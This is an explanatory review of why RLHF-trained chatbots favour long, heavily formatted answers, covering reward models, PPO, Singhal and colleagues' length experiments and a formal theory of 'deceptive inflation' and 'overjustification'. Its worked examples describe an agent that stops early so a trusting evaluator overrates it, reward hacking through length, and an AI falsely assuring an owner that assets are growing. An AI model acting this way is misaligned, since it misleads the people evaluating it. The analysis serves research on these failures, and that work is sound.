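# Verbosity, Length and Formatting Bias as Overjustification in Language Models Trained on Human Feedback

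## Why the length of chatbot answers became a question

Length bias is a preference for the longer of two answers beyond what its content justifies. Format bias is a similar preference for lists, headings, bold text, links or emojis. Researchers have studied both mainly in chatbots built on language models, because their makers use comparisons between answers to train the models and later to rank them against others. If the people who compare answers prefer long ones, training can give the model the same preference, and the scores others use to judge the model can also reflect it.

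*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating training on human feedback, includes an example of how answers grew longer. When asked for the five most common causes of stress among people, a model early in training answered in sixteen words, naming work, money, relationships, health and family. After further training on preferences, the model gave a numbered list of more than a hundred words. It listed pressure at work, money problems, an unhealthy lifestyle, unhappiness at home and uncertainty, and explained each in a sentence, with details such as tight deadlines, debt and poor diet.

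Suppose a paid rater has a minute to pick the better of the two answers. The rater learns a little from the extra text about how each cause produces stress, but most of it is familiar. The extra text doesn't help the rater judge whether these are the five *most common* causes, which was the question, because neither answer cites a survey or a count. The lists also differ, since uncertainty appears only in the long one, which combines family and relationships into a single item. Finding out which list is right would take far longer than a minute, but the rater can see immediately that the longer answer seems to have taken more effort.

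Formatting raises the same puzzle. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, compares two replies to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark room. The other has a title, bold headings, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for every day, a rule of thumb in monospaced type and a closing suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. It also gives more advice, such as getting morning light. Because the replies differ in both layout and content, a rater's choice between them would not show which difference decided it.

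### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

A language model writes one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it contains. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Here, the policy is the chatbot being trained, and each answer it writes is an action.

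A newly built model can only continue text. Its makers first turn it into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. For ChatGPT, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022).

A model that learns by imitation is limited by the quality of the examples people write for it. But Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. So the next step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered more than 64,000 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

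The pairs then serve to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it puts out a single number, the score *r*, for a prompt *x* and an answer *y*. To connect scores with choices, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂:

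$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If one answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the chance that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change this chance. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made.

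A preference pair records which answer the rater chose but not why. One rater may have picked the long answer for a useful fact in its third paragraph and another because it looked thorough, but the data records both choices identically. According to Lambert, the single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's culture and the interface used for the comparison.

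In the last step the policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm in the early work was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which moves the policy in small steps. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues the quantity to maximise is

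$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π^RL is the policy in training, π^SFT the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β the strength of the penalty. The reward model gives its score once, for the finished answer, so nothing in that score tells the policy which sentences earned it.

The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers have since added other stages, notably reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but the RLHF Book still attributes much of a modern chatbot's style and format to preference training.

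### Comparisons as a test

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key, so developers also use comparisons to find out whether training worked. They calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the model's answer to a baseline's. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions using a web browser. They reported a win rate of 56% against answers that people had written using the same browser, counting a tie as half a win.

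Human comparisons are slow and expensive, which has made judge models popular. A judge model is a language model that picks the better of two answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, a thousand comparisons cost $300 from crowdworkers and $12 from a pool of judge models. The judge models agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, and another human rater agreed with that majority 66% of the time. Much of the noise in these preferences comes from disagreement between people.

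When comparisons are used both to train a model and to evaluate it, a bias shared by the raters can look like progress. Suppose raters favour long answers for a bad reason. The reward model learns this preference, and the policy learns to write at length. A second group of raters, or a judge model, with the same bias then gives the policy a high win rate. Every number in the process improves, and nobody could tell from those numbers alone whether the model had become more helpful.

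### Answers grow longer

Developers noticed early that answers grew longer after RLHF. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues reported that their models had learned to write longer summaries than the human-written ones used for comparison. They called length a confounding factor because longer summaries cover more of the post but take more time to read, so which is better depends on what the reader wants. Two years later, OpenAI listed being "often excessively verbose" as one of ChatGPT's limitations. It blamed both its trainers' preference for longer answers "that look more comprehensive" and over-optimization, in which a model is trained to raise a score so far that the score stops tracking quality.

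Others looked for the cause in the training algorithm. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a study of how to keep PPO stable, described a "pattern collapse" in which the policy produces a few fixed patterns that earn high scores without pleasing human evaluators. One symptom was uniformly longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) reviewed the earlier reports and found that the field had "largely dismissed" the increase in length "as an artifact of PPO". This is slightly unfair to Stiennon and colleagues, who traced the longer summaries to their labelers' preferences. Still, earlier work had mostly mentioned length in passing, as a nuisance. Singhal and colleagues studied it directly, asking how much of the gain in reward came from length alone.

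Research on answer length has continued. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduced YapBench, a benchmark for overlong answers, and *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined whether the clinical answers that are preferred in comparisons are also the safe ones.

### Four explanations

Longer answers may be better. Singhal and colleagues grant that optimising for length can be legitimate, since a longer answer may carry more information. Someone who asks about the causes of stress, for example, may well want to hear how money worries contribute to it. If raters preferred longer answers for that added content, they chose correctly, training gave people what they wanted, and there is no bias to explain.

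Or longer answers may only look better. A rater short of time needs some cue to quality, and can see an answer's length before reading it. Lambert observes in *Lecture 9* that longer answers read as more thorough, helpful and trustworthy. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) adds that they are more likely to contain inaccuracies, which human evaluators may miss. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* gives an example of a reward model favoring a longer but false answer. Asked who Zou Kai is, a language model gave one answer that correctly described a Chinese gymnast and Olympic champion born in Sichuan in 1988. Another, longer answer falsely said that he was born in Hunan in 1981 and competed at the 2000 Sydney Olympics. The human rater preferred the correct answer, but the reward model gave the false one a much higher score.

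To separate these two explanations, *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of judge models, pairs original answers with either a version padded with filler or a version cut short. A judge that favors only length and one that favors quality will both pick the complete answer over the truncated one, so only the padded pairs can tell them apart. On those, the first judge will pick the longer answer, while the second will call a tie or lean towards the original. Ordinary comparisons are much less informative because they resemble the truncated pairs, with the longer answer often containing more.

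The extra text may also show work the model has done. An answer can be good in ways its reader cannot see, because the model may have checked several sources or ruled out a tempting mistake, and a reader given only the bare answer cannot credit it for that. Nakano and colleagues deliberately made such work visible in WebGPT by requiring the model to collect references while browsing, so that labelers could judge its accuracy without doing their own research. Intermediate steps and caveats can serve a similar purpose, but they take time to read, and a user who wanted only the fact has to read through evidence meant for someone else. In a theory of learning from human feedback published in 2024, Lang and colleagues used the term "overjustification" for behaviour in which a system gives up some real value to make its good work visible to an evaluator who cannot see everything.

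Finally, the training algorithm itself may lengthen answers, even if nobody prefers longer ones. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one way this can happen in PPO, which averages its loss (the quantity that training tries to minimize) over all the tokens of an answer. When an answer receives a negative reward, the penalty per token is roughly a quarter as large for a 400-token answer as for a 100-token one. A model that keeps receiving negative rewards can therefore lower its loss by writing longer answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues for a similar effect in GRPO, a newer algorithm common in the training of reasoning models, and attributes it to the way GRPO scales its updates by length.

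This last explanation cannot fully account for the longer answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, the average answer went from 278 to 570 characters when the researchers drew sixteen answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward score. That procedure does not update the policy, so the additional length must have come from the reward model's scoring. The result does not show whether the longer answers deserved their high scores.

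More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Raters might have a mild, justified preference for fuller answers, which the reward model exaggerates and the training algorithm then pursues until the extra length helps no one. But each explanation calls for a different fix. Correcting a win rate for length unfairly penalizes a model if its longer answers are better, but the correction is needed if they only look better, and raters then also need more time or some way to check the answers. If the extra text serves to prove that work was done, it could shrink once evaluators had another way to see the work. If the fault is in the loss function, the loss function has to change.

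Which explanation does the evidence favour, and is overjustification the right name for what it shows? The term applies only if the extra text makes the answer worse by the evaluator's own values and also reveals good work that the evaluator would otherwise have underrated. This excludes detail that readers are glad to have, since it doesn't make the answer worse on balance, and padding around a mediocre answer, where there is no good work to reveal.

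## What overjustification means, in formulas and an example

Overjustification is one of two failures that can follow when evaluators see only part of what a system did. For example, when ChatGPT searches the web before answering, the user can click thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing the pages the answer was based on. Earlier mathematical work on RLHF assumed that evaluators see everything. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption, kept the others, and worked out what training would then produce.

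### What the evaluator sees and what training learns

Their model follows a system that acts in steps, such as a program typing commands on a user's computer. At each step the world is in some state, which covers everything the evaluator might care about, seen or unseen. A complete run is a sequence of states, or history, *h*. Each state has a reward, which measures how good it is by the evaluator's own values, and the rewards add up to the history's return, G(h). A policy π produces some histories more often than others. Its true return J is the average:

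$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\,[\,G(h)\,]$$

The system sees the states themselves, while the evaluator gets only an observation of each, such as a line in a log file. Several histories can leave the same log, so the evaluator has to guess which one occurred. Lang and colleagues represent the guess as a belief B, which gives a probability to every history h′ that might lie behind the observations O(h). The evaluator then rates the run by its expected return under that belief:

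$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \sum_{h'} B(h' \mid O(h))\; G(h')$$

Suppose a job is worth 10 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the log doesn't record which happened. An evaluator who puts the chance of success at 40% will give the job 4 points whether it succeeded or failed.

When comparing two runs, the evaluator chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with G_obs in place of the score *r*. The learning algorithm, however, treats each choice as if the evaluator had seen the full histories. With unlimited comparisons it could work back from how often one run beats another to how many points better it is. But the points it recovers are points of G_obs. The policy therefore ends up maximising the observed return,

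$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\,[\,G_{\text{obs}}(h)\,]$$

and not J. A later paper on evaluators' beliefs, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), describes ordinary RLHF in the same way: it uses a wrong model of what the evaluator believes and hopes for the best.

This can happen even when the evaluator is careful. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-developed the theory, gives the example of a robot working in a room with no camera. Someone with perfectly calibrated expectations about that room still can't give useful feedback on what the robot did there. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, because they could then work out the average return without observing anything. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J in that case, but they call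 the conditions unrealistic.

### Two kinds of error

An evaluator can rate a history too high or too low. The overestimation error E+ and the underestimation error E− measure the two separately:

$$E^+(h) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(h) - G(h)), \qquad E^-(h) = \max(0,\; G(h) - G_{\text{obs}}(h))$$

For any single history, at least one of them is zero. If the evaluator overrates a run by 2 points, E+ is 2 and E− is 0. If the evaluator underrates it by 2 points, the values swap. In both cases E+ minus E− equals G_obs minus G. Averaging over all the histories a policy produces gives

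$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

A policy can therefore raise its observed return by doing better, by getting the evaluator to overrate it more, or by getting the evaluator to underrate it less.

Lang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of behaviour, according to which error changes and whether it rises or falls. Raising E+ is inflating, and lowering E− is justifying. A policy can also lower E+, which corrects an undeserved good impression, or raise E−, which hides good work. Raising either error misleads the evaluator, and lowering either one informs them. But other things being equal, only inflating and justifying increase J_obs, so training on ratings favours one behaviour that misleads the evaluator and one that informs them.

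### The definitions and the theorem

Both definitions compare a policy π with a reference policy π_ref.

Deceptive inflation (Definition 4.3) occurs when E+(π) > E+(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The evaluator overrates the policy π more than it overrates the reference policy π_ref, and π looks better as a result.

Overjustification (Definition 4.4) occurs when E−(π) < E−(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underrates the policy less than it underrates the reference policy, but the policy is truly worse.

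Neither definition includes intentions. Emmons told Filan that this was deliberate, because a system can arrive at such behaviour by trial and error, without any model of what people believe.

It may seem odd to count giving information as a failure. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could report last week's work in fifteen minutes and leave the rest of the hour for planning the next steps. If the student goes through last week's work in far more detail for the whole hour, the advisor knows more about it, but they plan nothing. Emmons's own example was a child who is supposed to be cleaning the house and takes the broom through the living room on every trip, so that the parents will see it. The detours slow the cleaning down and disturb parents who are trying to watch television. (In the costly signals that economists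 study, by contrast, the sender pays.)

The name refers to the overjustification effect in psychology, in which people who are rewarded for a task lose intrinsic motivation and come to depend on the reward to keep doing it. The theory of overjustification in models trained on human feedback has no counterpart to intrinsic motivation, so experiments on the psychological effect are not evidence about chatbots.

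How bad overjustification is depends on what J includes. Filan suggested that a system that works hard to keep people informed might be good, especially for someone designing the next version. Emmons agreed that he wouldn't call it a new danger. He saw it as a trade-off between being informed and getting the task done, and as a counterweight to the incentive to deceive. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on feedback that takes later consequences into account, also points out that Lang and colleagues count only the user's utility during the interaction. A paragraph that takes a reader's time today might prevent a mistake next week, and J would have to include that benefit before anyone could call the paragraph a loss.

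Theorem 4.5 assumes deterministic observations, meaning that each state always produces the same observation. Let π* be a policy that maximises J but not J_obs, and let π_obs be one that maximises J_obs but not J. Then π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof starts from the assumption that π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* and a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger for π_obs. This difference equals E+ − E−, so π_obs must have a higher E+, a lower E−, or both. A higher E+ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E− together with the lower J is overjustification. The proof requires deterministic observations only to establish that RLHF maximises J_obs. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

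They acknowledge that real people don't compute expected returns or form beliefs about the full state of a complicated world. They consider their evaluator an optimistic case because the failures appear even when people's choices follow a simple formula.

### Installing NumPy

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs the programming language Python on a user's computer and can then either stop or try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The evaluator sees only a log file. Python always installs and leaves a line in the log. The NumPy installation succeeds with probability *p*. By default the installer logs only errors, so a success leaves no trace. With a "verbose" option it also reports success, in a long printout that the evaluator would rather not see.

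Stopping there gives a return of 1. A quiet NumPy success gives 6, and a verbose one gives 6 − *r*, where *r* is the penalty for the unwanted printout. A failed attempt gives 0. The evaluator can confuse only quiet success and stopping early, because they leave the same log. Let *b* be the probability the evaluator assigns to quiet success when the log doesn't mention NumPy. The evaluator then rates such a log 6*b* + (1 − *b*), or 1 + 5*b*.

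Lang and colleagues ran simulations with *p* = 0.5, *r* = 1 and two values of *b*, 0.1 for a sceptical evaluator and 0.9 for a trusting one. The formulas give these values:

| Belief *b* | Policy | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Install quietly | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | Install verbosely | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Stop after Python | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Install quietly | 3 | 2.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
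| 0.9 | Install verbosely | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Stop after Python | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

Quiet installation has the highest true return, an average of 3, since half the attempts return 6 and half return 0. But the sceptical evaluator rates a silent log at only 1.5, so a quiet success looks 4.5 points worse than it is. Averaged with the failures, which the log does show, this gives a J_obs of 0.75 and an E− of 2.25. Verbose installation leaves the evaluator nothing to guess and has a J_obs of 2.5, the highest of the three, so training picks it. Compared with quiet installation, E− falls from 2.25 to zero, but the true return also falls by half a point. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up true return to prove that it did the work.

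Verbose installation looks better than stopping as long as *p*(6 − *r*) is greater than 1 + 5*b*. Solving for *b* gives the threshold

$$q = \frac{p(6-r) - 1}{5}$$

which is 0.3 here. Above it, training picks stopping. The trusting evaluator sees a log with no NumPy errors, assumes that NumPy is probably there and rates the run at 5.5, although the agent never tried to install it. Relative to quiet installation, E+ rises from 0 to 4.5 and J_obs from 2.75 to 5.5, which is deceptive inflation. The true return drops from 3 to 1.

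Quiet installation never scores highest, whatever the evaluator believes, because it earns the rating for a silent log only half the time, while stopping earns it every time. Filan and Emmons discussed overjustification as a tax on being cautious. That tax is worth accepting in this example, because scepticism lowers true return by half a point and trust lowers it by two.

Overjustification in this example requires the penalty for the printout to be above 0 and below 4 points. With no penalty, verbose installation would be as good as quiet installation, so proving success would not be overjustification. At 4 points or more, the threshold falls to zero or below, and the agent stops early even if the evaluator is very sceptical.

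The trusting case also shows a weakness in the definition. When the agent stops early, E− falls from 0.25 to 0 and J falls too, so the two conditions for overjustification hold. Lang and colleagues accordingly mark this case as both failures in their results. But E− falls because the agent no longer does any good work for the evaluator to underrate, not because it has revealed anything. A drop in both E− and J is therefore not enough to show that an agent accepted a lower J to make its good work visible. The agent must also still do the good work, and the evaluator must learn about it.

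The simulations involved no people or language models. The researchers trained a small reward model on the choice probabilities of an artificial evaluator and computed the best policy for it. Over a range of beliefs and costs, the results matched the predicted threshold except in four cases, where the agent chose verbose logging although the formula predicted stopping. The researchers tried another algorithm that was given the evaluator's beliefs. It learned to install quietly at both values of *b* because it could infer the evaluator's preferences from ratings of incomplete logs.

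Overjustification doesn't have to involve longer output. In a companion example, an agent has installed some drivers and can either stop or try to install CUDA, software for running computations on graphics chips. The attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, and failure is heavily penalised, so stopping is best. But the evaluator is 90% sure that a log with nothing about CUDA means that the agent tried, failed and suppressed the error message. Training then favours the risky installation with full logging, because this shows that the agent isn't hiding a failure. With the paper's numbers, the true return falls from 1 to −2.5.

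### What can stay hidden in a written answer

A user can see all of a chatbot's answer, but not all of a computer's contents. Emmons told Filan that no behaviour is hidden when someone asks ChatGPT who the first US president was, because that person can see and evaluate the whole conversation. On this strict reading, G_obs equals G and both errors are zero. A fully visible answer therefore can't be a case of overjustification, however long it is, and a preference for length would need another explanation.

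Work done with tools fits the theory much better. If a model searches the web, the reader may get a summary without seeing the pages. If it writes a program, the user may never look at the code, or may not be able to read it. Emmons expected such cases to become more common, and they were part of why he wrote the paper. WebGPT's collected references served much the same purpose as the verbose log.

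Checks that a model made before answering are a harder case. A reader usually values a check because it makes the answer more likely to be right, so a description of the check can serve as evidence. In the NumPy example, the installer writes the log, and the evaluator's belief rules out any history that couldn't have produced it. But a chatbot writes its own report, and it can write "I compared three sources" after three searches or after none. Lang and colleagues leave this problem out of their analysis. They mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing, but in their model observations depend only on the state of the world, not directly on what the system does.

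A rater can read every word of a biography without knowing that the birthplace is wrong. One could treat the correctness of the answer as a part of the state that the reader can't observe, and the belief B as the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Emmons suggested something similar when he told Filan that a chess program that examines ten times as many positions as its opponent can be thought of as seeing something the opponent can't. But he added that "we don't say anything precise about this bounded rationality". Lang and colleagues suggest that practical work could model people's expectations about the features of a situation that matter to them, instead of their beliefs about the entire state. Correctness would be one such feature. Applying their definitions to it is reasonable but goes beyond what they proved.

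Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a right answer is worth 10 points to the reader and a wrong one 0. The reader gives a short answer a 60% chance of being right. A longer version with supporting detail takes more time to read, which subtracts 1 point. In one case, the detail raises the reader's estimate to 80% for every answer, right or wrong. In another, it raises the estimate to 80% for right answers but lowers it to 20% for wrong ones, because the detail helps the reader spot mistakes.

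| Answer | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Long, raises trust in every answer | 8 | 7 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Long, helps the reader spot mistakes | 8 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Both long versions meet the definition of overjustification relative to the short one, since J and E− fall. The version whose added detail makes every answer more convincing is also deceptive inflation, because readers trust the wrong answers more, which raises E+. The version that exposes mistakes is only overjustification. Researchers have to measure readers' beliefs about right and wrong answers separately to tell the two versions apart, since average confidence can rise with either.

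The example also assumes that the reader would have trusted the short answer too little. If the reader had started at 95%, the main error would have been overrating the wrong answers, with little underestimation to correct.

### Compared with what?

No real chatbot meets the conditions of Theorem 4.5. Nobody knows the truly best policy for a chatbot, so it can't serve as the reference. No chatbot maximises J_obs exactly either, because its developers have a limited number of comparisons and usually penalise it for drifting far from the fine-tuned model.

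The definitions still apply because they need only some reference policy. The central step of the proof also carries over, since Lang and colleagues state it as a lemma about any two policies. If one policy has a lower J and a higher J_obs than the other, it must exhibit at least one of the two failures relative to the other. In the theorem, the lower J follows from comparing with the true optimum, but an arbitrary reference doesn't guarantee it, so for a real model someone has to measure whether J is lower.

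Whether a behavior counts as overjustification can depend on the reference. Verbose installation is overjustification relative to quiet installation, but relative to stopping after Python, it raises the true return from 1 to 2.5 and removes the evaluator's overestimate. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had considered a definition that let people choose any reference. They decided against promoting it because a poor choice could easily change what the definition meant, though he thought some alternatives to the true optimum could be sensible.

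An overly ambitious reference also causes problems. Filan pointed out that the best possible policy might explain many things that are hard to explain, so an ordinary model could count as deceptive just for teaching less.

For answer length, a better reference than the model before preference training is one that does the same work and reaches the same conclusions but leaves out the extra text. Preference training may make a chatbot more useful overall, which would raise its J above the earlier model's. The definition of overjustification would then not be met, even if half of every answer were wasted. Researchers can approximate the better reference by editing answers down or by instructing the same model to be brief. Both methods are imperfect, since an editor may cut something the reader needed, and a model that writes less may also reason less.

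Even with a good reference, evidence that readers overrate long answers would not show that training had chosen the wrong ones. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which the evaluator overrates the truly best action, and another in which the chosen action is underrated but still not the best available. The errors measure only how accurate the evaluator is, so judging whether the extra text was worth having requires J.

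### Five readings of a longer answer

The explanations for longer answers can now be stated as changes relative to a shorter answer with the same work behind it. One of them, a bare taste for length, requires a separate column in the table for the rating, because the theory assumes that ratings always follow J_obs. If raters enjoy long answers for their own sake, length is one of the things they value, and J rises with it. But raters might also pick the longer answer out of habit, without believing it is better or getting anything from it, and then the rating rises while J_obs does not. If the table treated the rating and J_obs as the same, any habit that raised ratings while J fell would automatically count as one of the two failures.

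The fifth reading, a training artefact, is extra length that comes from the algorithm alone. Entries in bold are changes that the formal definitions require, and the other entries describe the typical case.

| Reading | True return J | Observed return J_obs | E− | E+ | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real helpfulness | Up | Up | Little change | Little change | Up |
| Taste for length | Same or down | Same or down | Little change | Little change | Up |
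| Overjustification | **Down** | Up | **Down** | Same or down | Up |
| Deceptive inflation | Usually down | **Up** | Any | **Up** | Up |
| Training artefact | Same or down | Same or down | Little change | Little change | Same or down |

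## How training turns a preference for length into longer answers

Preference data that only slightly favours longer answers can produce a model that writes much longer ones. A reward model trained on the data can learn to use length as a shortcut for predicting the labels, and the policy can then raise its score by writing more. Singhal and colleagues measured each of these steps in 2023. They built their policies and reward models on Llama-7B, a small open model from that year, so their numbers are dated, but researchers still compare new remedies with theirs.

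### A slight lean in the labels

Singhal and colleagues used three sets of preference pairs, of which only WebGPT records the choices of hired raters. It contains about 19,600 comparisons between answers to open questions. In Stack, which contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers and was instructed to make one of them unhelpful.

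Always picking the longer answer would match the label in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs, compared with 50% for random picks. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used dialogues collected by Anthropic, in which the longer answer won 58% of the comparisons and the shorter one 40%. These figures alone don't show a bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

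The preference for longer answers adds little reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55.7% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points. A reward model that had learned nothing else from WebGPT would score the longer answer 0.23 points higher and would be wrong almost as often as right. But a policy can get that bonus on nearly every prompt by writing more, whereas getting a difficult fact right raises the score only if the reward model can detect that it is right.

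### The reward model learns the easy part

Singhal and colleagues measured how closely reward followed length by taking sets of eight answers to the same prompt and correlating their lengths with their scores. A correlation of 1 means that scores rise with length in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Yet the WebGPT reward model picked the preferred answer in only 61.5% of test pairs, about six percentage points more than always choosing the longer answer would.

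A reward model's scores can correlate strongly with length even when raters only slightly prefer longer answers. The correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length, so a reward model that learned only length would have a very high correlation even if length predicted the raters' choices badly.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, confidence stayed close to zero, so the model had hardly learned to tell the two answers apart. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, the longer answer was the preferred one. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always ranked the longer answer higher. The researchers suspect that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer is the preferred one, has an outsized influence on what the reward model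 learns.

Reward models rely on length partly because the rest of the task is hard. A small reward model can't easily check whether an explanation of binocular vision is correct, but length is easy to pick up. Singhal and colleagues also tried a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but it was only marginally more accurate.

### The policy collects the reward

During PPO training, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Reward also rose. Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length to see how much of that rise remained.

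They sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bucket. The weighted average of these differences is the non-length reward gain, or NRG:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bucket *b* from both models together, and N is the number in all buckets.

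Suppose short answers receive an average reward of 0 before training and 0.1 after it, while the average for long answers goes from 0.8 to 0.9. If the share of long answers rises from 10% to 90%, the overall average reward goes from 0.08 to 0.82, a gain of 0.74. Only 0.1 of that gain, or about 14%, comes from higher rewards for answers of the same length, and the rest comes from the shift toward long answers.

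| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Non-length share with a stronger drift penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |

Few WebGPT answers from before training were as long as those from after it, so the 2% figure is based on a small overlap in length. The researchers repeated the comparison with triple the usual penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, which kept the lengths closer together. The share rose to 15%, still a small part of the gain. Stack's result was different, perhaps because its answers were already near the length limit, or because answers to technical questions differ more in ways a reward model can learn.

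NRG divides up reward without measuring quality. A longer answer may contain an extra fact that deserves a higher score, but NRG would still count those points as a gain from length.

### A reward for length and nothing else

The next experiment took the learned reward model out altogether. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with PPO on a reward that depended only on the number of tokens:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

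The reward is highest when the answer is exactly L tokens long. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a simpler control, they drew eight answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the longest. The pool of judge models from *AlpacaFarm* compared each result with the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers on 500 prompts. The table gives the win rate, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

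| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did almost as well as the learned one on WebGPT and slightly better on the other two datasets. This is a poor result for the learned reward models, which were supposed to learn what people value in an answer.

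The other rows show that the judge models did not simply prefer longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers won only 48% of comparisons, although it was longer on average than the answers of the policy trained for length. On RLCD, removing the drift penalty produced answers of 163 tokens that barely beat the fine-tuned model, while the 98-token answers won 64%. Training for length must have changed something besides length that the judge models preferred.

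Singhal and colleagues suggest that the length-only policy improved because the drift penalty steered it towards adding content. A policy can reach a length target by repeating itself, but repetitive text is very unlikely under the fine-tuned model, so it incurs a large penalty. Describing things more fully reaches the same length with a smaller one. If this is right, the experiment provides little evidence about whether judges reward padding.

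In a further comparison on WebGPT, longer answers earned more reward, but the judge models preferred them only about half the time. The researchers rescaled the reward during training by subtracting a running average and dividing by the standard deviation. The resulting policy wrote 128 tokens on average, compared with 230 after standard PPO. The reward model scored the longer answers 0.3 points higher on average, but the shorter ones won 49% of comparisons. On the other datasets, the same change lowered quality, and the rescaled policy won only 46% and 41% of comparisons.

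The extra hundred tokens on WebGPT raised the reward model's score, but the judges showed no preference between the longer and shorter answers. The theory of overjustification assumes that the learned reward matches the evaluator's own ratings, so it doesn't cover text that exploits a gap between them. The judges were also language models, so the result would be more convincing with human judges.

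PPO alone did not lengthen the answers in these experiments. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO with that reward did not make answers longer. This makes sense, because a short refusal is often harmless.

### Do reward models go further than people?

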